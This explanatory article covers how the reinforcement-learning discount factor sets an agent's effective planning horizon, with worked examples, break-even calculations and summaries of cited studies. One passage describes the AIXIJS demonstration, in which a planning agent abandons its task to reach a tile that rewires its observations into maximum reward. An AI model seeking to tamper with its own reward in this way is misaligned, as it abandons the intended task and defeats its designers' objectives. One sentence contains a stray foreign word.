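# How the Discount Factor Sets an AI Agent's Planning Horizon

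## What a discount factor does to delayed consequences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Many actions have delayed consequences, so the agent's designer must decide how much a reward a hundred steps away counts compared with a reward now. The usual method is to use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, while a distant reward counts nearly as much as a present one when γ is close to 1.

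Discounting is older than reinforcement learning. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces it to a model of choice over time that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. The mathematicians Richard Bellman (in 1957) and David Blackwell (in 1962) then studied it for long sequences of decisions, according to Dewanto and Gallagher's *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021).

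### From single rewards to a return

An agent acts in steps, each of which may last a fraction of a second or a month. At each step, the agent receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and a new state.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example of an agent in state 65 with four possible actions. It picks the second, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. Its next action brings a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65. It picks the second action again, but now receives a reward of 5 and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because the environment can be random, though the probabilities stay fixed. After each action, the agent learns only its reward and its new state, not which action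 would have been best in the long run.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may name one action per state or give each action a probability. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and no reward counts after the end. For example, a game ends when a player wins, and a drone's flight ends when its battery is empty. Some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end.

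The mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state and reward for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that would change them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose only input is its current camera image. The robot can receive identical images while moving at different speeds, and the same action then leads to different places. Adding speed to the state fixes the model.

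Sources differ on whether γ belongs in that list. Bista includes it. Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, leaves it out of the formal definition and introduces it later, with the agent's objective. This choice bears on whether γ describes the task or only the method for solving it. The reasons for discounting also divide into those about the task and those about the method.

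The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by its discount weight:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₖ

Here Rₖ is the reward k steps ahead, and R₀ is the reward for the action the agent takes now. If the rewards are 2, 0 and 5 and γ is 0.5, the return is 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25.

Bista's drone example shows why the return matters more than the immediate reward. The drone provides wireless service from the air and earns a high reward for hovering over a dense cluster of users, but its battery is low. If it stays, the battery may die and end all further reward. Flying to the charging station earns less at first but possibly much more later. Leaving can therefore give the higher return, provided that the later rewards keep enough of their weight.

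Even differences in γ that look negligible can greatly change the weight of delayed rewards. The table gives γᵏ, the weight of a reward k steps ahead, relative to an immediate reward's weight of 1.

| γ | 10 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

At γ = 0.9, a reward of one million 100 steps ahead weighs about as much as a reward of 27 now. At γ = 0.999, it weighs about as much as 905,000 now. The weight never reaches zero, but at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, no realistic reward could affect a decision. The three entries along the table's diagonal are nearly equal, which shows that when γ gains another nine, such as from 0.9 to 0.99, a reward ten times as far away has about the same weight. This pattern is the basis for the rule of thumb that an agent's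 effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps.

### How a late reward reaches an early decision

An agent that had to add up every possible future before each action would never finish. It doesn't have to, because the return has a convenient structure. Every term after the first contains at least one γ. Take that γ out, and what remains is again a return, the one that starts a step later:

return now = reward + γ × return from the next step

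The same relation holds for averages. The value function gives, for each state, the return an agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows a given policy. Writing V(s) for the value of state s, and s′ for the state that comes next,

V(s) = average of [R₀ + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. It expresses a state's value in terms of one step's reward and the discounted values of the states that can come next, rather than as a sum over all future rewards. For the best possible policy, the equation has the same form, except that the agent picks whichever action makes the right-hand side largest.

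A small calculation shows how a reward affects the values of earlier states. Suppose a robot is in a corridor, five moves from a charging station. Moving into the station gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while the other moves along the corridor give no reward. The robot's starting cell also has a side exit, which gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, we first guess a value of zero for every cell, then repeatedly apply the equation to all cells at once.

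After the first sweep, the cell next to the charging station has the value 10. The starting cell has the value 5, which comes from the exit because the station's reward has not reached it yet. The second sweep gives the next cell back a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the third and fourth sweeps give the two cells behind it 8.1 and 7.29. On the fifth sweep, walking down the corridor is worth 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 6.56 at the starting cell. This is more than the exit's 5, so the best first action changes from leaving to walking. Each sweep after the first carries the reward one cell further back and multiplies it by γ, so the result matches the direct sum, 10 × 0.9⁴.

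Sweeping of this kind requires full knowledge of the environment's rules. An agent without that knowledge can apply the same equation to its own experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it has reached. This is temporal-difference learning, which current systems still use. As Bista points out, a deep Q-network (which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table) trains on a temporal-difference target. The discount factor is therefore part of every update such a system makes.

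### Four reasons to discount

The total reward in an endless task can be infinite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and an agent that receives 2 per step both have an infinite total, so comparing totals does not show that the second is doing better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the second has a return of 20. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise introduces discounting as a way around a technical problem.

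An alternative to discounting an infinite sum of rewards is to rank policies by their average reward per step, which stays finite. However, Kaelbling and colleagues observe that this measure cannot distinguish a policy that collects a lot of reward early on from one that does not, because any early gain disappears in the long-run average. If every episode is sure to end, the undiscounted sum is finite and γ can equal 1.

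The second reason is that the algorithms converge. If one sweep of the Bellman equation is applied to two different tables of value estimates, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, a standard result that Dewanto and Gallagher set out. Repeated sweeps therefore approach a single answer from any starting guess. If the largest error in the initial guess is 100, 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 are guaranteed to bring it below 1. At γ = 0.999, the same guarantee requires 4,603 sweeps. At γ = 1, the guarantee no longer holds, and repeated sweeps may never converge.

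Discounting also reduces noise when an agent learns from samples, because distant, unpredictable rewards carry less weight, though it biases the estimates relative to the true undiscounted values. Kaelbling and colleagues think mathematical convenience is a dominant reason the discounted model has received so much attention. That seems right, since neither convenience nor noise reduction has anything to do with the agent's purpose.

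Uncertainty about survival is a different sort of reason to discount, since it concerns the world. Suppose that at every step there is a fixed chance, 1−γ, that the process stops for good, for example because an engine fails or somebody switches the robot off. A reward k steps ahead arrives only if the process survives k steps, which has probability γᵏ. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted return, without assuming any impatience. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard rate, the chance of ending per unit of time, of 1% per step. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this equivalence assumes the hazard is the same in every state and whatever the agent does. A drone that can fly into a storm or around it affects its own hazard, so a single constant γ misstates the risk.

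Finally, someone may simply prefer that good things come sooner. Economists call this time preference, and it is easy to confuse with other reasons for valuing earlier rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher list several such reasons together under the time value of rewards: people's wish to have rewards now, inflation, the interest that money can earn, and the risk that a business fails. Only the first is a preference about time itself. In *Time discounting and time preference*, a review of three decades of research on how people choose between earlier and later outcomes, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) insist on separating time preference from the many other considerations that affect such choices.

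Of the four reasons, only the preference for sooner rewards is a value judgement, which no record of failures could show to be wrong. Two of the others, a finite sum and a convergent algorithm, are requirements of the method. The last, a survival chance, is a forecast that evidence can correct. For example, if machines of a certain type fail once in a thousand steps, their chance of surviving each step is 0.999, so a γ of 0.9 would be inaccurate.

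The arithmetic, however, is the same in all four cases. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a neat illustration. With probability 1−γ the episode ends and the agent keeps only the present reward; with probability γ it continues and the agent has the present reward plus the value of the next state:

V(s) = (1−γ)R₀ + γ(R₀ + V(s′))

Multiplying this out gives R₀ + γV(s′), the ordinary discounted recursion. The paper adds γ because its recursion might not converge otherwise, and then interprets γ as a chance of survival.

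A discount factor affects an agent's behaviour in the same way whatever the designer's reason for choosing it, so one added for convenience still changes what the agent is trying to do. Zhao's example is a navigation task that gives a reward of 1 only on arrival. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry, since it gets the same reward for arriving late. With γ = 0.99, an arrival reward 20 steps ahead weighs 0.82 and one 40 steps ahead weighs 0.67, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route. This is often welcome, but a designer who wanted only a stable algorithm has also built an agent that gives up later gains for earlier ones. Zhao holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but concedes that in practice people lower it because deep networks then perform more stably, even where the objective includes no discounting.

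### From a factor per step to a rate per year

Economists and governments usually express the same idea as a percentage per year, the discount rate r. If money earns interest at the rate r, then 100 today becomes 100 × (1 + r) in a year, and a sum due in a year is worth 1/(1 + r) of its face value now. When one step is one year, this gives

γ = 1/(1 + r), or equivalently r = (1−γ)/γ

A discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to γ = 0.971. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1%, and γ = 0.9 to about 11%.

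For steps shorter than a year, the discount factor γ and the annual discount rate r are related by γⁿ = 1/(1 + r), where n is the number of steps in a year. An agent that acts once a month with γ = 0.99 discounts at 12.8% a year, more than twelve times the rate of an agent with the same γ that acts once a year. The length of a step is therefore needed to work out how quickly an agent discounts over calendar time.

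A high discount factor means patience, while a high discount rate means impatience. Confusingly, some writers on reinforcement learning, including Zhao, also call γ the "discount rate". In what follows, γ is always the discount factor per step, r is always the discount rate per year, and rewards have a capital R. δ (delta) stands only for the rate of pure time preference, the part of a discount rate that reduces the weight given to welfare merely because it comes later. The two rates need separate symbols because r can be well above zero while δ is zero, for instance when the discount comes entirely from the risk that a benefit never arrives.

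## How the discount factor becomes a horizon

A discounted agent strictly has no horizon, because the weight of a delayed reward never reaches zero. The rule of thumb gives it an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) give the usual interpretation that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes approximately 100 future steps into account. Summing the weights gives this figure, and so does a calculation about survival.

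### Two derivations of 1/(1−γ)

Let S be the sum of the weights of all rewards, starting with the immediate one:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ shifts every term one place along:

γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the 1. Hence S(1−γ) = 1, and S = 1/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 100. Without discounting, 100 such rewards followed by nothing would give the same total. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this quantity the quasi-horizon and defines it as the total remaining weight divided by the weight of the present step.

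The other derivation uses the survival reading of γ, in which the process ends with probability 1−γ after each reward. Let L be the expected number of rewards. The first reward is certain. With probability γ the process then continues, and because the risk is the same at every step, it can again expect L rewards from there:

L = 1 + γL, so L = 1/(1−γ)

A process with a 1% chance of ending at each step lasts 100 steps on average. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mean of 99 because it numbers the steps from 0, so the hundredth reward arrives at step 99.

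The two results agree because the expected length of any random process equals the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the process reaches each step. Under a constant hazard, that probability is the discount weight, γᵏ. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses the same identity for other distributions of episode length, weighting step h by the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. A constant γ corresponds only to a constant hazard. If the hazard is uncertain, the weights can become hyperbolic, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows.

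### What a constant hazard implies

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) remarks that people often mistake the discounted setting for one with an infinite horizon. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, every run eventually ends, at an unknown time. A run can end through a breakdown or some other event. In a model of a military campaign, for example, 1−γ can be the chance that the war ends at each step.

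An agent with a deadline 100 steps away has 40 steps left after taking 60. If the episode instead has a constant 1% chance of ending at each step, the agent's horizon stays 100 steps ahead on average, whether it has survived 60 steps or 6,000.

The lifetimes also vary widely. At γ = 0.99, half of all runs end within 69 steps, but a minority of long runs raises the mean to 100. About 37% of runs last longer than the mean, and 1% last longer than 458 steps.

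For real equipment, this can be a poor description. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates γ for an industrial process that has one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The paper concludes that values extremely close to 1 are appropriate in engineering.

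But the same γ implies a mean lifetime of about 56 years, with a 37% chance of lasting longer than that. It also implies that a plant in its fiftieth year is no more likely to fail than a new one, whereas machines that wear out fail more often as they age. The paper calls geometric discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime. This γ was fitted only to the 70% chance of lasting 20 years, so its predictions for other periods are guesses.

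If a simulator already has a 1% chance of ending the episode at each step, a designer who adds γ = 0.99 to represent that same risk counts it twice. A reward's expected weight is then multiplied by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 per step, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

### How much weight lies beyond the horizon

An effective horizon of 100 steps sounds like a range of vision, with nothing visible past the hundredth step. The weights do not stop there. All rewards from k steps ahead onward have a combined weight of

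γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ/(1−γ)

Rewards k or more steps ahead have a combined weight of γᵏ/(1−γ). Dividing this by the total weight of all rewards, 1/(1−γ), gives their share, γᵏ, which is also the weight of the single reward at step k. At γ = 0.99, rewards 100 or more steps ahead have 36.6% of the weight. As γ approaches 1, the share beyond 1/(1−γ) steps approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%.

An agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 has a discounted return of 100. About 37 of that comes after the nominal horizon of 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, and about 13 comes after step 200. A planner that stopped calculating at the nominal horizon would leave out more than a third of the return it was supposed to maximise.

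Two other measures are more exact about what they leave out. The half-life is the number of steps after which the weight has fallen by half. Setting γᵏ = ½ and solving for k gives

half-life = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

Since the weight and the remaining share are the same number, half of the total weight also lies within one half-life. For a stricter cut-off, replace the half with any small share ε. The ε-effective horizon is the number of steps that holds all but a share ε of the total weight:

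ε-effective horizon = ln ε / ln γ, rounded up to a whole step

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight beyond it | Half-life | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9% | 6.6 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6% | 69.0 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 692.8 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

About 95% of the weight lies within three nominal horizons and about 99% within four and a half. The 44 and 4,603 in the last column match the earlier counts of Bellman sweeps because γᵏ had to fall below 0.01 there too.

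Authors use "effective horizon" for different quantities. Holme and colleagues use it for 1/(1−γ), whereas Hutter uses it for the half-life, so at γ = 0.99 the term can mean 100 steps or 69. Hutter's introduction mistakenly gives the effective horizon as approximately ln(1/γ), which is about a hundredth of a step at γ = 0.99 and shrinks as γ approaches 1. The same introduction states that the horizon grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and a table later in the paper gives the correct half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The horizon is therefore of order 1/ln(1/γ), which is almost the same as 1/(1−γ) when γ is close to 1 (99.5 against 100 at γ = 0.99).

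Nobody can simulate an endless run, so *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the ε-effective horizon to replace the full return with a finite one. The paper multiplies the return by 1−γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The finite return is then at most ε below the full one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the same limits on rewards to bound the difference in value between policies that começar identically. At γ = 0.99, for example, two policies that act identically for 459 steps differ in value by at most 1% of the maximum, whatever either does afterwards.

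Cutting off the calculation early, though, changes the agent's objective. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, gives an example of an agent that plans six steps ahead on a grid. The agent searches for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile alters the agent so that everything it observes afterwards brings the maximum reward. The agent searches normally until this second tile is within six steps, then abandons the search and heads straight for it. The hard cut-off makes the second tile's value jump from zero to a large amount in a single move. Under discounting alone, its value would instead rise by a factor of 1/γ with each step closer.

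### Why a large late loss still counts

The shares in the table are shares of weight, so they show how much of a return lies beyond a given step only if rewards stay about the same size. A single very large reward or loss at step 500 can dominate the return even when step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the present.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, therefore put the size of the largest reward into the horizon. They assume that every expected reward lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. If a calculation stops after T steps, the worst case is that it misses a reward of Rmax at every later step. Those missed rewards are worth

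Rmax × γᵀ/(1−γ)

Kearns and Singh require this to be no more than ε, which here is an amount of return and not a share of it. Solving for T gives what they call the ε-horizon time:

T ≥ (1/(1−γ)) × ln( Rmax / (ε(1−γ)) )

The exact solution has ln(1/γ) where this formula has 1−γ. Because 1−γ is slightly smaller, the formula gives a slightly longer T than necessary, which is safe.

When γ = 0.99 and the tolerated error is 1, T is 461 steps if no reward exceeds 1. This nearly matches the 459 in the table because the maximum return is 100, so an error of 1 is 1% of it. T rises to 1,152 steps if the largest reward is 1,000, and to 1,843 if it is one million. All three agents are equally patient because they have the same γ, and T differs only because their largest rewards differ.

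The horizon grows logarithmically with the largest reward. Each doubling of that reward adds one half-life, about 69 steps, because that much extra delay halves the reward's discounted value.

The result applies to losses too. In an endless task, adding the same constant to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. Kearns and Singh use this to drop the assumption that rewards are never negative. The horizon then depends on the difference between the worst and best possible rewards, so a possible loss of 1,000 lengthens it as much as a possible gain of 1,000. Ju and Lan (2023) derive a formula of the same form in *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon*, with the range of possible costs in place of Rmax. Their problems include planning the use of hydroelectric and thermal power stations.

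Suppose an action gains 1 now and causes a loss of 1,000 after k steps. At γ = 0.99, the loss outweighs the gain as long as 1,000 × 0.99ᵏ is greater than 1, which holds up to k = 687. That is almost seven times the nominal horizon of 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, so a large enough consequence can still determine the agent's choice well beyond that horizon.

Even a very large disaster can be too far away to affect the agent's decision. Multiplying the loss by another thousand, to one million, extends its reach by only 687 steps. At 5,000 steps, the loss would have to be about 7 × 10²¹ times the immediate gain to change the decision. Very few tasks have rewards on that scale, and designers often restrict rewards to a narrow range, which removes even this limited protection.

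Kearns and Singh also connect the horizon to learning time, observing that no algorithm can get close to the best return in fewer actions than roughly the horizon time. An agent that averages its rewards over an endless run can make up for early mistakes, but a discounted agent can't, because its early rewards carry the most weight. For discounted agents, they therefore prove only that after a number of actions that grows polynomially with the horizon and the size of the problem, the agent has a near-optimal policy from the state it has reached.

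### Converting steps into time

All of these horizons are counts of steps, so the same γ = 0.99 produces very different agents on different clocks:

| Length of one step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | about 4 days |
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 1 month | about 8 years |
| 1 year | 100 years |

The relation γⁿ = 1/(1 + r) also gives the horizon that a yearly discount rate implies. A rate of 3.5% a year on daily steps needs

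γ = 1.035^(−1/365) ≈ 0.999906

The effective horizon is then about 10,600 days, or 29 years. Rounding γ to four decimal places, 0.9999, shortens it to 27.4 years. With yearly steps, the same rate gives γ = 0.966 and a horizon of 29.6 years, slightly longer because reward within the first year is not discounted.

An agent that also acts once a day but has γ = 0.99 is less patient than that value may suggest. Its horizon is 100 days, and its discount rate is about 3,800% a year. It gives a reward one year away 2.6% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 96.6% at the 3.5% rate.

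Systems with short time steps need a γ very close to 1 for the same reason. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ = 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, for a program that played the video game Dota 2. Each step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so the program's horizon of 6,300 steps is just under 14 minutes of play.

### Changing the step length without changing γ

Suppose an engineer has a robot that acts once a second with γ = 0.99, and speeds it up to ten actions a second so that it reacts faster. If γ stays at 0.99, the horizon is still 100 steps, but those steps now last 10 seconds instead of 100. The robot now gives much less weight to anything a minute away, even though nobody edited the objective. To keep the old weights, the engineer would need to set γ to 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.998995. In general, the new γ should be the old γ raised to the power of the new step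 length divided by the old one.

The rewards may need adjusting too. A robot that earns 1 per step earns ten times as much per second after the change, so a one-off reward of fixed size becomes relatively less important. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the return defined in continuous time relates to the return defined over fixed steps. They report that naively applying a step-based algorithm leaves the two definitions misaligned, and that a simple modification brings them closer.

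Holme and colleagues faced this problem when they trained agents to control a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which waves of combustion travel round a ring-shaped chamber. Depending on the experiment, the agents adjusted the fuel pressure every 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. A fixed γ of 0.975 gives a horizon of 40 steps, which would have been 10 time units at the shortest interval and 320 at the longest. Any difference in results between the two could then have come from how often the agent acted or how far ahead it planned.

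Their remedy was to fix the horizon in time, Tₕ, and compute γ from the interval Δt between actions:

γ = 1 − Δt/Tₕ

With Tₕ = 10, γ is 0.975 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. They chose 10 units because the engine takes that long to replenish its fuel, and found that training went better than with one fixed γ. Even with this rule, some intervals are harder to learn from than others. At the shortest interval, the agent has to work out which of the 40 decisions within the horizon caused a later success or failure, while at the longest, the horizon covers barely more than one decision.

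This formula and the power rule agree when steps are short compared with the horizon, but diverge when steps are long. For example, when γ = 0.975 at an interval of 0.25, the horizon is 10 time units and a reward 8 time units away has a weight of about 0.44. At an interval of 8, the power rule gives γ = 0.44, which keeps that weight but lengthens the horizon to more than 14 time units. The formula that Holme and colleagues use keeps the horizon at 10 but cuts the reward's weight to 0.2. With steps that coarse, a designer cannot preserve both the horizon and the weight of a reward at a given date.

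## When a different discount factor changes the chosen action

Two agents with different discount factors often behave identically. If one action gives at least as much reward as another at every later step, it is at least as good under any discount factor γ. Changing γ can change which action is better only when one gives more reward than the other at some steps and less at others.

### The break-even discount factor

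Suppose an action saves an amount c now and causes a loss L after k steps. The discounted loss is γᵏL, so the agent takes the action when

γᵏL < c

Setting the two sides equal and solving for γ gives the break-even discount factor:

γ* = (c/L)^(1/k)

An agent with γ below γ* takes the saving, and an agent with γ above γ* avoids the loss. If L is smaller than c, γ* is above 1, so every discounting agent takes the saving, as would an agent that added up the rewards without discounting.

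For example, an agent can service a machine now for 100, or skip the service and pay 1,000 for a repair when the machine breaks down 50 steps later. The break-even discount factor is (100/1,000)^(1/50) ≈ 0.955. At γ = 0.95, the discounted repair cost is 77, so the agent skips the service. At γ = 0.96, it is 130, so the agent services the machine. The effective horizons are 20 and 25 steps, so the agent with γ = 0.96 prevents a breakdown well beyond its effective horizon.

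The break-even value also depends on the size of the loss. With the saving still at 100 and the delay still at 50 steps:

| Cost of the repair | Break-even γ | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.998 | 525 steps |
| 200 | 0.986 | 73 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.955 | 22 steps |
| 100,000 | 0.871 | 8 steps |

An agent with a horizon of 8 steps can thus act on a disaster 50 steps away, while an agent with a horizon of 500 steps ignores a slightly unfavourable trade at the same distance. Solving the break-even condition for k instead gives a behavioural horizon, the longest delay at which a loss can still change the action:

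k* = ln(L/c) / ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.99, this is 229 steps when the loss is ten times the saving, compared with the earlier 687 steps when the loss is a thousand times the gain. If the loss is uncertain, L is its expected size, so a 1% chance of a repair costing 100,000 counts the same as a certain repair costing 1,000.

Suppose the agent faces the service decision at every step, and each skipped service causes its own breakdown 50 steps later. The break-even value stays at 0.955 because c, L and k do not change. An agent with γ = 0.95 saves 100 per step for the first 50 steps. After that, it saves 100 and pays 1,000 at every step, a net loss of 900, but it still skips the service. Its past decisions caused the repairs it is paying for now, and the repair from skipping the next service is 50 steps away. More training would not help, because the agent's estimates are already correct.

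The formula also covers giving up a small reward for a larger one later. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an endless task in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take equally long to return to the start, the agent switches to the larger reward when γ rises above (1/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.87.

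### Choices that switch more than once

In these examples, raising γ changes the choice once, from the early benefit to the better long-run total. But a higher γ doesn't always move an agent towards the better total. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a counterexample in a small environment shaped like a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ².

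| γ | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

The returns are equal when 50γ − 50γ² = 10, which has two solutions, γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. Below 0.276, the gain of 50 is discounted so heavily that the net return is less than 10. Between the two values, the net return exceeds 10 because the gain keeps enough of its value and the loss one step later is discounted noticeably more. Above 0.724, the loss offsets so much of the gain that the net return is again less than 10.

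Without discounting, left gives a total reward of 10 and right gives 0. Agents with very low or very high discount factors both choose left, and raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the agent switch to right, which lowers its undiscounted total from 10 to 0. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the agent discounts. If the process has a 50% chance of ending at each step, right has an expected reward of 12.5, because the process can end after the agent gains the 50 and before it loses the 50. If the designer chose γ = 0.5 for convenience, the agent gives up a reward of 10 by choosing right.

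Descartes' rule of signs, a theorem about polynomials, limits the number of break-even values of γ. There can be at most as many as there are sign changes in the step-by-step differences between the two actions' rewards. Skipping the service instead of paying for it gives differences of +100 and later −1,000, which change sign once, so there is at most one break-even value. Going right instead of left gives −10, +50 and −50, which change sign twice, so there are at most two.

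More sign changes allow more switches. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that even in a problem with only two actions, the optimal action can switch any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. An agent that behaves the same way at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may therefore still behave differently at γ = 0.95.

Samiei and colleagues then measured which discount factors work best in grid worlds. In one task, an agent had to collect 40 rewards in two clusters. When the clusters were tight, the best γ was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, it was 0.969, or 32 steps. A task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit needed a horizon of about 128 steps.

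Since no single value suited every task, Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns several tables of action values, each with its own γ. A small network, trained towards the undiscounted return, sets the weight of each table in each state. They gave the agent three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each, and ran the experiment with ten random seeds. Its return stayed between 36 and 40, comparable with the best single discount factors. In the last task it always collected the prize, worth 36 points, but collected the remaining 4 less reliably. In five of those runs, the network gave more weight to discount factors that perform worse on their own.

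The results are promising but come from small grids. The experimenters also reset the agent's exploration whenever the task changed, so the agent did not have to detect the changes on its own. They chose a separate initial learning rate for each task, so the method avoids tuning γ but still requires other tuning.

### A goal that the planner never reaches

Discounting can also stop an agent from finishing a task that is well within its horizon. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts in cell 0 and its goal is cell 5. It can move one cell left or right, and a move from cell x costs x + 1. At cell 0, trying to move left leaves it where it is, at a cost of 1. Once it reaches the goal, there are no further costs.

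Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying in cell 0 costs 1 per step forever, an infinite total, so the robot should obviously walk. With discounting, however, the infinite cost becomes 1/(1−γ), and the robot compares

- staying: 1/(1−γ)
- walking: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

At γ = 0.9, staying has a discounted cost of 10 and walking has one of about 11.4, so the robot stays. It then faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never leaves. The two costs are equal at γ ≈ 0.916, and the robot walks only when γ is above that value.

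At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, so the robot's planning covers the goal, which is five steps away. But discounting removes most of the penalty for never reaching it. The robot's choice also depends on its starting cell. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 2 walks to the goal, while one that starts in cell 1 goes back to cell 0 and stays there.

Georgiev and colleagues concede that a careful choice of γ can prevent this, but they regard discounting as a heuristic that has little place in robotics. They prefer to have the robot minimize what it actually uses, such as time or energy, and to end the task at the goal. That works when the task has a goal the robot can reach, but it doesn't help with tasks that never end.

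### How discounting changes the value of information

An agent that is unsure of its situation can give up some immediate reward to find out more before it acts. The benefit comes later, so a lower γ makes gathering information less attractive.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, compared two such agents. A reward-only planner valued a test purely for its effect on later rewards. An information-gathering agent also received a bonus for each test, equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty. In the Diagnosis task, the agents had to identify which of four conditions was present. Each test cost 1 and was right 80% of the time, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and a wrong one cost 50. In the Bandit task, they could inspect four options at 0.5 per inspection before choosing one. The best option paid 10 and the others paid 1. Each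 agent played 500 episodes at each value of γ, with these success rates:

| Task | γ | Information-gathering agent | Reward-only planner | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | −1.6 |
| Diagnosis | 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | +1.0 |
| Diagnosis | 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | +7.0 |
| Diagnosis | 1.00 | 97.4% | 89.6% | +7.8 |
| Bandit | 0.90 | 59.2% | 64.0% | −4.8 |
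| Bandit | 0.95 | 60.4% | 63.4% | −3.0 |
| Bandit | 0.99 | 85.6% | 63.6% | +22.0 |
| Bandit | 1.00 | 86.2% | 70.0% | +16.2 |

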